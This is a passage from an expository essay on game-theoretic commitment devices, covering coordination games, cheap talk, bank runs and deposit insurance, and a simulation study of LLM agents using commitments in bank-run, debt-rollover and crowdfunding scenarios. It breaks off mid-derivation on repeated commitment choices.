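# Commitment devices used on coordination failures: collisions, escalation and lock-in

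## Coordination failure, conflict and commitment

A coordination failure happens when parties expect different things of each other and so reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. For example, when a phone call drops and both callers ring back at once, each hears a busy signal. A commitment is an act by which an agent binds itself to a course of action, so that departing from it becomes impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment device is the means of binding, such as a contract, a staked deposit, published code or an automatic trigger. Both ideas belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and the economist Thomas Schelling did much to develop both. In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), he argued that negotiators can gain by visibly giving up some of their own options. In *The Strategy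 of Conflict* (1960), he asked how people who cannot talk to each other still manage to meet.

A commitment device can fix a coordination failure, because an agent that has bound itself is easy to predict. It can also make the failure worse. The outcome depends largely on why the agents failed to coordinate.

Two software agents act for different companies that want to merge their customer records overnight. Each agent must write its company's records in one of two data formats, A or B, and the merge works only if the formats match. The first company's systems handle A slightly better and the second's handle B slightly better, but both companies gain far more from either match than from a mismatch. The agents have never dealt with each other, and each must write its file before it sees the other's. The first writes A and the second writes B, so neither company gets a usable file. Either agent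 would have switched formats if it had known which one the other would use.

### Four games

Game theorists write such situations as tables. The rows are the first agent's options and the columns are the second agent's. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff and then the second's. A payoff roughly measures how much an agent wants that outcome. The agents choose without seeing each other's choice.

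The simplest case is a pure matching game, such as which side of the road to drive on.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of choices in which no agent could have done better by changing its own choice alone. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a philosophical study that shaped much of this vocabulary, adds that nobody regrets their choice after learning how the others chose. Nothing in the table favours left over right. A driver should keep left if oncoming drivers are more likely than not to do the same.

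In an assurance game, or stag hunt (after a story in Rousseau), everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating is risky because others may not.

| | Joint action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint action** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Safe action** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Again there are two equilibria, and this time both agents prefer the same one, but they can still fail to reach it. Let *p* be the probability an agent assigns to the other joining in. Joining then yields 4*p* on average, while the safe action yields 3 for certain, so joining is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 3/4. An agent that has no idea what the other will do, and sets *p* at 1/2, expects 2 from joining and so takes the safe action. Lewis treats the required confidence as a measure of how hard an equilibrium is to reach. In his extreme example, a millionaire will divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him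 $10, but will keep whatever he is sent if even one does not. Lewis would keep his $10. If each of the other 999 independently paid with probability 99.9 per cent, all of them would pay only about 37 per cent of the time.

The data-format case is a battle of the sexes, a game that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957 with a story about a couple choosing between a prize fight and a ballet. Both players want to make the same choice, but they disagree about which choice is better.

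| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. Suppose the second agent insists on B with probability *q* and gives way with probability 1 − *q*. The first agent then expects 3(1 − *q*) from writing A and 2*q* from writing B. It has reason to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, since otherwise it would choose the option with the higher payoff. Setting 3 − 3*q* = 2*q* gives *q* = 3/5. The game is symmetrical, so the first agent also insists on A with probability 3/5.

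Each agent's expected payoff is 3 × 2/5, or 1.2. They match on A when the first insists and the second gives way, which has probability 3/5 × 2/5, or 24 per cent. They match on B with the same probability, so they match 48 per cent of the time. In the other 52 per cent of cases they fail, either because both insist (36 per cent) or because both give way and each writes the format it likes less (16 per cent).

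An average of 1.2 is poor, since even the agent that gives way in a successful match gets 2. The agents would do much better if both could see a coin toss and wrote A on heads and B on tails. They would then never mismatch, and each would average 2.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) shows the same advantage for a version of the game with slightly different payoffs.

Agents that don't know each other could do worse than the mixed-equilibrium benchmark. An agent that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option expects a payoff of 1.5 from insisting and 1 from giving way, so it insists. If both agents reason this way, they mismatch every time.

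The prisoner's dilemma looks similar on paper and works quite differently.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Even perfect predictions of each other's choices would not help, because each agent's best choice does not depend on what the other does.

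In the format game, the payoffs are the same whether both agents insist or both give way, but in the game of chicken, it is worse if both insist. Two drivers race towards each other, and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. Each would next prefer that both swerve, then to swerve alone, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The format game shares this feature if two insistent agents overwrite each other's records, because that is worse than the merge not happening.

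### Where expectations come from

In all of these games except the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's right choice depends on what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the resulting regress with Schelling's example of a couple who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should look on the second floor if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs to be confident about her confidence, and so on without end.

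Common knowledge would stop the regress. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on. Suppose an administrator writes privately to each of the two format agents and recommends A. Both know of the recommendation, but neither knows that the other received it. If the administrator instead posts the same recommendation where each agent can see the other reading it, it becomes common knowledge, and the agents are much better placed to coordinate.

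The agents don't need perfect common knowledge. Lewis points out that an agent has a decisive reason to do its part once it is confident enough that the others will do theirs, and the payoffs determine how confident it must be. In the format game, the first agent should write A if it thinks there is at least a 2/5 chance that the second will write A. The second agent, which likes A less, should write A only if it thinks there is at least a 3/5 chance that the first will, so a hint can be strong enough for one agent but not the other.

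Agents can sometimes coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In another exercise, two people each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than that; 36 of 40 people claimed $50. These trials were informal, but Judith Mehta and colleagues later ran similar controlled experiments with money at stake. The $100 exercise is more informative here because nearly everyone chose the even split, even though each person would have liked a larger share. Focal points can also fail when agents notice different ones. If two agents need to choose the same format, one may settle on A because it comes first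 in the alphabet, while the other settles on B because more firms use it.

When the same situation recurs, past behaviour can help agents coordinate. A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. Lewis's stricter definition requires everyone to conform to the pattern, to expect everyone else to conform, and to have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also want full conformity as long as at most one person deviates, and there must be an alternative pattern that people would have wanted to maintain in the same way. All of this must be common knowledge.

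According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and one of the disputes matters for bad conventions. Seumas Miller noted that the habit of playing safe in a stag hunt fails Lewis's test, because someone who plays safe does not care what the others do. A group can still get stuck in that habit, with each member playing safe because the rest do, and the looser definition covers this case.

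Conventions also cause failures when agents in the same encounter follow different ones. Hammond, Chan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. A second model, GPT-4 Vision, described each traffic scene to them. Copies without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, because both models were trying to clear a path and differed in the convention they had learnt. But the researchers built the clash in deliberately and used models that are now several generations old, so the figures give little idea of how often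 deployed systems would clash in this way.

### Commitments, promises and threats

The two format agents have no convention and no obvious focal point. Either agent can create the expectation by binding itself to a choice and letting the other see it.

Hammond and colleagues describe a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is impossible or would leave one significantly worse off. They call it credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. A commitment can therefore change what another agent does only if it is binding and the other agent observes it before choosing and believes it.

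In the running example, breaking a commitment is costly enough to deter the first agent only if the penalty is greater than 2. Suppose the first agent places a deposit *d* with a third party, which it forfeits if it writes B. If the second agent writes B anyway, the first can honour its commitment and earn 0, or break it and earn 2 − *d*. When *d* is less than 2, the first agent does better by breaking its commitment, and a second agent that knows the payoffs can work this out in advance.

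Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* contains the standard example of a commitment that nobody observed. The Soviet Union has switched on a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the attack comes a few days before the planned announcement. The machine is irrevocable, as its builders intended, but it deters no one because the other side doesn't know about it. A commitment can also fail because the other side sees it but doesn't believe it. For example, the second format agent may see the deposit but suspect that the third party will quietly hand it back.

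A commitment can be unconditional, a promise or a threat. An unconditional commitment fixes the agent's choice whatever the others do, as in "I will write A." In the game of chicken, a driver makes one by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A promise binds the agent to do something the other agent wants if the other does its part, as in "Write A tonight and I will write B tomorrow." A threat binds the agent to harm the other if the other does, or fails to do, a specific thing, as in "Write B and I will reject your company's files for a month."

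An agent has to deliver on a promise if the promise works, and has to carry out a threatened punishment, which usually hurts both sides, if the threat fails. The agent would rather not do either when the time comes, so it needs a device to bind it. A warning needs no such device because it only reports what will happen anyway. For example, if the first company's software really cannot read B, its agent can point this out.

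A device that makes promises credible can serve threats just as well. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The extortion is more profitable if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data on payment. They also warn that agents able to bind themselves may make incompatible commitments, which they cannot all honour without a bad outcome for everyone, and may rush to bind themselves first, which some writers call a commitment race.

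### Failures of expectation and conflicts of interest

Agents have a conflict of interest when they rank the available outcomes differently. The format agents have one, since the first prefers to match on A and the second on B. This conflict is not necessarily why they failed.

A coordination failure is a mere coordination failure if it would end once all the agents expected the same outcome, because none of them would then gain by departing from it. The format agents' mismatch is an example. Had both expected to match on A, the second agent would have earned 2 by going along and 0 by holding out. The prisoner's dilemma is not a mere coordination failure, because if both prisoners expected mutual cooperation, each could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. A crash in chicken is one when each driver expected the other to swerve, even though the drivers' interests differ sharply.

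In the assurance game, an agent that chooses the joint action alone has suffered only a coordination failure. The same is true of two agents that both stay safe because each wrongly doubted the other's willingness to join. But if both stay safe because each correctly expects the other to do so, their expectations already agree on the worse of the two equilibria. This is lock-in, in which agents keep to a convention they know is worse because no agent gains by being the only one to leave it.

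Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents differently, by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective, and in its strict form it requires identical preferences over outcomes. Teammates who win or lose a prize together meet that requirement, but rivals for a single prize don't, even if their ambitions are alike. Conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly overlap, that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could gain without anyone else losing. The remaining category, collusion, is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing.

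In the format game, the frontier consists of the two matches, (3, 2) and (2, 3). The agents' preferences differ and the mismatch at (0, 0) lies off the frontier, so it counts as conflict. The prisoner's dilemma also counts, as does even the assurance game under a strict reading of the definition, because each agent in the assurance game would rather see the other stranded.

| Game | Failure | If both came to expect the better outcome | Strict category in the taxonomy |
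|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Mismatch (0, 0) | Neither gains by departing | Miscoordination |
| Assurance game | One acts alone (0, 3) | Neither gains by departing | Conflict |
| Battle of the sexes | Mismatch (0, 0) | Neither gains by departing | Conflict |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect (1, 1) | Each gains by departing | Conflict |

This is a difference of classification more than of substance. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "conflict" more broadly than is usual. They also allow that miscoordination can occur where objectives are not entirely identical, and they name having several incompatible solutions as one possible cause of conflict. Lewis drew the boundary differently. He held that a coordination problem needs only a predominance of common interest, meaning that the agents' payoffs differ little within any one cell compared with how much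 payoffs differ between cells. In one of his examples, where two people want to meet but prefer different places, the largest gap is 0.5 within a cell and 1.5 between cells. The gaps in the format game are 1 and 3, which is the same ratio.

The conflict of interest contributes little to the failure when each agent only mildly prefers one match. If each agent values its preferred match at *h* and the other match at *l*, then in the mixed equilibrium each insists on its preferred match with probability *h*/(*h* + *l*), and they mismatch with probability (*h*² + *l*²)/(*h* + *l*)². With payoffs of 3 and 2, that is the 52 per cent found above. If both agents instead value either match at 2.5, there is no conflict, yet they still mismatch 50 per cent of the time, so the mild preference adds only two percentage points. A stronger conflict matters more, since payoffs of 9 and 1 raise the rate to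 82 per cent, but a shared expectation would end the failure even then.

Whether a failure is labelled miscoordination or conflict affects both the forecast and the remedy. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but think greater capability may make conflict worse. The remedies they propose also mostly differ: communication, norms and better models of other agents for miscoordination, and measures such as incentive schemes and ways of establishing trust for conflict. Two agents that ruin a merge over a mild preference for one format belong with miscoordination on both counts. The two incompatible files alone don't show whether the agents misjudged each other or were each holding out for the better deal, so telling the failures apart requires testing more than the outcome.

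## What binding adds when only expectations are missing

The two format agents failed because neither could tell what the other would write, and a commitment by one of them would have fixed that. Suppose the first agent places a deposit of 3, which it forfeits if it writes B, and the second agent sees this before writing. The deposit is more than the 2 needed to make the commitment credible, so the second agent can expect the first to write A. The second agent then gets 2 from writing A and 0 from writing B, so it writes A too. The files always match, and the first agent gets a payoff of 3 and its deposit back.

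In this leader mechanism, one agent commits, and the other sees the commitment and matches it. Both do better than in the mixed equilibrium, where each averaged 1.2. Even the follower, which gets the format it likes less, gains 0.8. The public coin toss was fairer, at 2.5 each, but the total is the same, and it works only if the agents have already agreed what heads and tails mean.

Leadership also works in the assurance game, where an agent needed to be 75 per cent sure of the other before joining in. An agent that sees the other bound to the joint action gets 4 from joining and 3 from playing safe, so it joins. The leader still bears a risk, because it gets 0 if the follower never learns of the commitment and plays safe. If the follower learns of it with probability *r*, the leader expects 4*r*, so it should commit only when *r* is at least 3/4. The threshold is the same as before, but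 it now applies to the reliability of a communication channel instead of another agent's intentions, and a channel is usually easier to test.

The prisoner's dilemma shows where the mechanism stops. If one prisoner binds itself to cooperate, the other still does better by defecting.

### Four conditions

Only one agent may lead, because if both post deposits at the same time, one on A and the other on B, they are certain to mismatch.

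The follower also has to see the commitment before choosing. If the second agent has already written B, the first agent could match it and earn 2 without a deposit. With the deposit in place, switching to B would earn −1, so the first agent can do no better than 0.

Both agents must understand the commitment the same way. If format A has an old version and a new one, a commitment to "A" can still produce two incompatible files. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of what unenforceable messages can achieve, gives the example of the modern Greek word "ne", which means "yes" but sounds like "no" to an English speaker.

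Finally, the leader has to choose well, because the follower will match a poor choice as readily as a good one. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the one by the station. If Susan commits to the one by the station, Roberto will go there too, and each will get 2 less than if she had committed to a good restaurant.

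### What a plain announcement already does

But Susan does not need to bind herself, because she can tell Roberto where she is going. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether a listener should believe such a message about the speaker's plans.

A message is self-committing if the speaker has reason to follow through once the listener believes it. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him to go there, so she wants to go there too. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If Susan were going to Eatery 3, she would gain nothing by sending Roberto to Eatery 2.

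The message "I will write A" passes both tests in the format game, as long as only the first agent speaks. If the second agent believes the message and writes A, the first gets 3 by also writing A and 0 by writing B. If the first agent secretly planned to write B, it would not want its message believed, because it would get 0 if the second wrote A and 2 if the second wrote B. The message is credible without a penalty, so the deposit of 3 added nothing. The same holds for two drivers choosing a side of the road, who have no conflict of interest.

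Even then, listeners may not believe the message. Every game with cheap talk has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore all messages, so speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this is unrealistic among people who share a language. A shared language is a less safe assumption for software agents from different companies, but commitments depend on it just as much, because a follower that misreads a message will probably misread a contract too.

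The prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. A prisoner who promises to cooperate has no reason to follow through, and wants the other to believe the promise whether or not it is sincere. A contract binding both prisoners could solve the problem by penalizing defection, but not by giving either prisoner new information.

### Aumann's objection

If announcements work whenever only expectations are missing, binding adds little. The game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), gave an example where announcements might not work, a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs from the assurance game above. Farrell and Rabin call the hunters Artemis, who picks the row, and Calliope, who picks the column.

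| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Let *p* be the probability that Calliope hunts the stag. Artemis then expects 9*p* from the stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from rabbits, so she should hunt the stag only if *p* is at least 7/8. She would like to reassure Calliope by saying "I will hunt the stag." This message is self-committing, since if Calliope believes it, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to go after the stag even if she plans to hunt rabbits herself. She then catches 8 without competition instead of 7, so she would send the same message either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

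A small penalty answers the objection. Lying gains Artemis at most 1, the difference between 8 and 7, so a deposit greater than 1 that she loses by hunting rabbits makes the lie unprofitable. Her message is then both self-signalling and self-committing. She needs a deposit greater than 7 only to make hunting the stag her best choice even when she expects Calliope to hunt rabbits.

Aumann's objection applies only when an agent that plays safe gains when the other takes the risk. In the earlier assurance game, an agent that plays safe gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to lie about its plans.

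Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate. Farrell had argued in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. A hunter who settles on rabbits before speaking has good reason to lie, while one who speaks before deciding may well follow through. Charness tested this with students, most of whom kept their word when they sent the message before choosing. Binding can therefore solve the problem Aumann identified, but in practice talk may often be enough.

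### Bank runs and guarantees

A bank depositor is in much the same position as Artemis. A depositor who intends to withdraw still wants everyone else to leave their money in, so that depositor would say "I'm staying" anyway. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of this problem, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through it with numbers.

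In Diamond's example, 100 people deposit $1 each. The bank puts the money into projects that return $2 per dollar after two periods but only $1 if the bank ends them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and the bank cannot check. It offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after the first period and divides whatever remains among those who wait. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $32. The remaining $68 grows to $136, and each of the 75 who wait gets about $1.81, so waiting pays better than withdrawing.

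If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early, each depositor who waits gets 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*), which falls below $1.28 once *f* exceeds 56.25 per cent. A patient depositor who expects more withdrawals than that should withdraw as well. If 79 people try to withdraw, their claims come to $101.12 and the bank cannot pay them all. So there are two equilibria, one in which only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw and one in which everybody does. The 75 patient depositors are playing an assurance game.

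A small scare is not enough to start a run, because a patient depositor who expects 27 per cent to withdraw will still wait. Diamond argues that a run needs something that nearly all depositors see and believe others see too. A false newspaper story can start a run, because even depositors who know it is false may expect the others to act on it.

Deposit insurance removes the problem by making each depositor's payoff independent of what the others do. If a government guarantees the $1.81, a patient depositor has no reason to take $1.28, however many others withdraw. None of the patient depositors runs, so the bank pays everyone from its own assets. Most promises have to be carried out when they work, but this one costs the government money only if it fails to convince depositors, at least in a model where the bank's investments are sound. Diamond and Dybvig note that a government is a natural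 provider because it can raise taxes, which makes its guarantee believable when the bank's own would not be.

The bank can also commit to stop paying after a fixed number of withdrawals. If it stops after 25, patient depositors know that $68 will stay invested, so they have no reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig found that this commitment works perfectly when the bank knows how many people will need their money early. When that number is uncertain, the commitment can fall short of the best outcome, which deposit insurance can still achieve.

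All of this assumes that expectations cause the run. Diamond and Dybvig contrast their account with Irving Fisher's older view that depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value and no longer cover what it owes. In that case, a guarantor would have to pay. Guarantees also create incentive problems, which *Bank Runs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper that extends the model, counts among the drawbacks of deposit insurance. A depositor with a guarantee has less reason to care how the bank invests.

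### Commitments among language-model agents

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests commitments in a similar setting, using agents built on large language models (LLMs). Its simulator, FRAIL, puts the agents into three financial situations. Software keeps the accounts and enforces any commitments.

- **Bank run.** Fifteen depositors hold 15 units between them and decide in each of twelve rounds whether to stay or withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit and staying to the end pays 1.114, if the bank survives. It has little cash and must sell assets at a discount to meet withdrawals.
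- **Debt rollover.** Eight creditors have lent to one borrower, and their loans fall due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each creditor can then demand repayment or extend the loan by a round. The borrower's first assets mature only in round 4, and selling them earlier brings 0.7 per unit.
- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14, and they have nine rounds to do it. A successful launch pays 1.15 per unit. Unpledged money earns 3 per cent a round, so each backer has a reason to wait for the others.

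In the baseline condition, agents cannot communicate and see the overall financial state one round late. Each reports a probability of withdrawing (or pledging), and the simulator draws the action from it. Fu and colleagues then compared three ways of committing.

With paid offers, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay agents who agree to keep their money in. An agent that accepts cannot leave before the term ends and is paid only if the venture succeeds. With central agreements, the same player asks for commitments without paying for them, and a signatory can leave after one round's notice. With coalitions, the depositors, creditors or backers organise themselves. In the bank run, a member must wait three rounds to leave and can never rejoin. Members can see one another's balances, and a majority can vote to publish the group's total to outsiders.

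Seven models each played five episodes of every combination, so each cell in the table below covers 35 episodes. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax-M3.

| Arrangement | Exit | Bank survives | Borrower pays all debts | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | 8 (23%) | 6 (17%) | 27 (77%) |
| Paid offers | None during the term | 19 (54%) | 18 (51%) | 34 (97%) |
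| Central agreements | One round's notice | 25 (71%) | 22 (63%) | 30 (86%) |
| Coalitions | Advance notice, no return | 26 (74%) | 20 (57%) | 30 (86%) |

Every form of commitment raised the success rate in every setting. Success rates differed much less among the three designs than between having commitments and having none. Compared with central agreements, coalitions succeeded in one more bank-run episode out of 35 and two fewer debt-rollover episodes.

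A second set of runs also supports the ranking. Fu and colleagues made the financial conditions easier or harder for four of the models. Under the harder conditions, coalitions saved the bank in 15 of 20 episodes and central agreements in 6. In debt rollover, central agreements succeeded in 16 of 20 and coalitions in 5, so the best design does seem to depend on the situation.

### Why stronger binding did not do better

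Paid offers bind most tightly, but they never produced the highest total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. Fu and colleagues point to the cost of the offers. Promised payments count among the bank's debts, so a bank that buys many commitments weakens itself, and the central players made few offers. In the bank run, paid offers locked in an average of 8.9 units, compared with 10.2 under central agreements and 11.9 under coalitions. In crowdfunding, paid offers produced the most launches, but these came in round 3.3 on average, compared with 3.4 in the baseline and 1.3 under coalitions.

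The experiment shows that agents can stabilise a system with commitments that they are free to leave after notice. It does not show that irrevocability itself is a drawback, because paid offers differ from the other designs in payment as well as exit terms. They also differ from coalitions in who starts the process.

Timing mattered in all three settings. Of the 29 baseline failures in debt rollover, 26 happened before the borrower's first assets matured. When agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, 82 per cent of episodes succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent or less. Part of that difference may come from the models themselves, since a model inclined to stay is probably also inclined to commit. But agents that had not committed also behaved differently. In bank runs, their average probability of withdrawing stayed near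 20 per cent under coalitions but rose towards 53 per cent in the baseline. One uncommitted Claude Sonnet 5 depositor put its probability of withdrawing at 5 per cent and gave the certified total of other depositors' commitments as a reason.

The simulator's accounts suggest that binding also limited how much could be withdrawn, which no announcement could do. The bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units. If depositors have locked in more than 6.52 of the 15 units, and the bank owes no extra payments, it stays solvent even if everyone else withdraws. Coalitions locked in 6.35 units on average in the first round alone. A depositor who sees the total pass 6.52 no longer needs to trust the others' intentions, at least until coalition members start to give notice.

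### Who gained, and how far the results reach

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. Most of the improvement under bank-run coalitions came from Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which went from no successes to five out of five, and from Qwen3.8 Flash and MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.6 Terra failed all five times with a coalition, as it had without one, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no room to improve because its depositors always saved the bank even without a coalition. In debt rollover, it succeeded four times out of five under coalitions and never in any other condition. In crowdfunding, Claude Sonnet 5 never launched the project either with central agreements or with no arrangement, but its welfare score was lower with central agreements (0.48) than with no arrangement (0.63), on a scale from 0 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best.

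Five episodes are too few to say much about any one model. Fu and colleagues calculate that no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 per cent, and five successes in five with a rate as low as 57 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra's results illustrate the problem. With paid offers, it saved the bank in two of five attempts under standard conditions but in all five under the harder ones.

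Every agent in an episode ran on the same model, so depositors may reason alike and reach the same outcome, good or bad, more often than a mixed group would. The baseline failure rates are weak evidence about real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose the financial parameters to make failure likely without coordination. The baseline bank-run prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk", which may have encouraged depositors to leave.

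No condition let the agents talk without committing, which is the most important gap in the case for binding. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a commitment mechanism also got certified and more timely information about one another. Some of the improvement may have come from that information. Better evidence comes from human players. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) studied a game in which everyone's payoff depends on the group's lowest effort. They found that letting players gradually commit to what they said worked better than several kinds of nonbinding talk.

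### Why these commitments do not collide

FRAIL is an exception to the rule that only one agent may lead. Up to fifteen depositors can commit in the same round, without knowing who else is doing so, and no harm follows because they all commit to keeping their money in. Each commitment makes the others safer to honour, and nobody has to give way. The same is true of two hunters who both commit to hunting the stag.

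The agents' interests still differ a little. A crowdfunding backer would rather pledge last and earn interest in the meantime, and a depositor would rather have the others locked in while remaining free to leave. These differences can delay commitments or result in too few of them, but they cannot make one commitment incompatible with another. In the format game, by contrast, a second commitment is harmless only if it names the same format as the first, and each agent earns 3 by choosing the format and 2 by following.

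## Simultaneous commitments that cannot both be honoured

That one-point difference gives each format agent a reason to commit before the other. Suppose both post a deposit of 3 on the same evening, the first on A and the second on B, and neither learns of the other's deposit until both are in place. Either agent would lose more than it gained by switching, so both devices work as intended, but the commitments are incompatible and the merge fails.

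### A choice between committing and waiting

Adding a stage to the format game lets us work out how often this should happen. Each agent first decides whether to commit to its preferred format or wait, without seeing the other's decision. Both then see any commitments and write their files. If only one has committed, the other follows, and the committed agent gets 3 while the follower gets 2. If neither has committed, they play the original game and average 1.2 each.

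| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Wait** | 2, 3 | 1.2, 1.2 |

There are two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits, and each agent prefers the one in which it commits. So the agents now have to settle who commits instead of which format to use, and they know no more than before. Anything that could settle who commits, such as a rule that the older company goes first, could have settled the choice of format directly.

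Without such a rule, the natural benchmark is again the symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents randomise in the same way. Let *c* be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing then yields 3(1 − *c*), because it pays 3 if the other waits and nothing if the other commits. Waiting yields 2*c* + 1.2(1 − *c*). Setting the two equal, as before, gives:

3 − 3*c* = 1.2 + 0.8*c*, so *c* = 1.8/3.8 = 9/19, or about 0.47.

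Each agent's expected payoff is 3 × 10/19, or about 1.58.

| Who commits | Probability | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.4% | 0 |
| Only one | 49.9% | 2.5 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.2 |

The option to commit therefore raises the merge's success rate from 48 to 63 per cent, even though both agents commit in more than a fifth of cases. The option cannot hurt in this equilibrium, because an agent that waits gets 2 if the other commits and an average of 1.2 if it doesn't, so waiting always secures at least 1.2. This holds even if a collision does real damage. If two committed agents overwrite each other's records and lose 2 each, each agent commits with a probability of only 31 per cent and the expected payoff falls to 1.45.

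But a coin toss that both agents can see gives each 2.5, with no deposits and no collisions. Commitment closes less than a third of the gap between 1.2 and 2.5.

### Why the equilibrium is little comfort

The figure of 1.58 assumes that each agent commits with a probability of exactly 9/19 and that the other expects this. Two agents that have never met have no reason to settle on that number. Each will probably estimate the chance that the other commits and choose whichever option looks better, which means committing if the estimate is below 47 per cent.

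Suppose each agent estimates a 40 per cent chance that the other will commit. Committing then appears to yield 1.8 and waiting 1.52, so both commit, and they are certain to collide and get nothing. This happens because both relied on the same wrong estimate, not because either reasoned badly, was greedy or wanted to harm the other.

If both agents put the probability at 50 per cent instead, waiting looks slightly better, at 1.6 against 1.5, so both wait and are back in the original game. A ten-point change in their estimate therefore moves them from certain collision to no commitment. Neither estimate results in one agent leading and the other following, which requires one to expect a commitment and the other to expect none.

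The collision is a mere coordination failure. If both agents had expected the first to lead, the second would have waited and earned 2. Agents could usually adjust once they discovered the misunderstanding, but these commitments prevent them from doing so.

### When the agents can try again

Suppose the agents can try again the night after a failed merge, and each night's delay reduces the value of a match by a tenth. Let *V* be an agent's expected payoff when there is no way to commit. A mismatch is then worth *w* = 0.9*V* instead of 0, because it leads to another attempt.

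If the other agent insists on its preferred format with probability *q*, insisting yields 3(1 − *q*) + *wq* and giving way yields 2*q* + *w*(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* = (3 − *w*)/(5 − 2*w*), which gives

*V* = (6 − *w*²)/(5 − 2*w*).

Substituting 0.9*V* for *w* produces 0.99*V*² − 5*V* + 6 = 0. One solution is above 3, which is more than either agent can ever get, so *V* is the other, about 1.96. In this equilibrium, each agent insists 84 per cent of the time, so they match on only 27 per cent of nights, but they do eventually match, after 3.7 nights on average.

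Now let the agents choose once, before the first night, whether to commit, and let commitments bind on every later night. Two incompatible commitments mean that the merge never happens. If neither agent commits, each can expect *V*. Setting 3(1 − *c*) equal to 2*c* + *V*(1 − *c*) gives

*c* = (3 − *V*)/(5 − *V*), or about 0.34.

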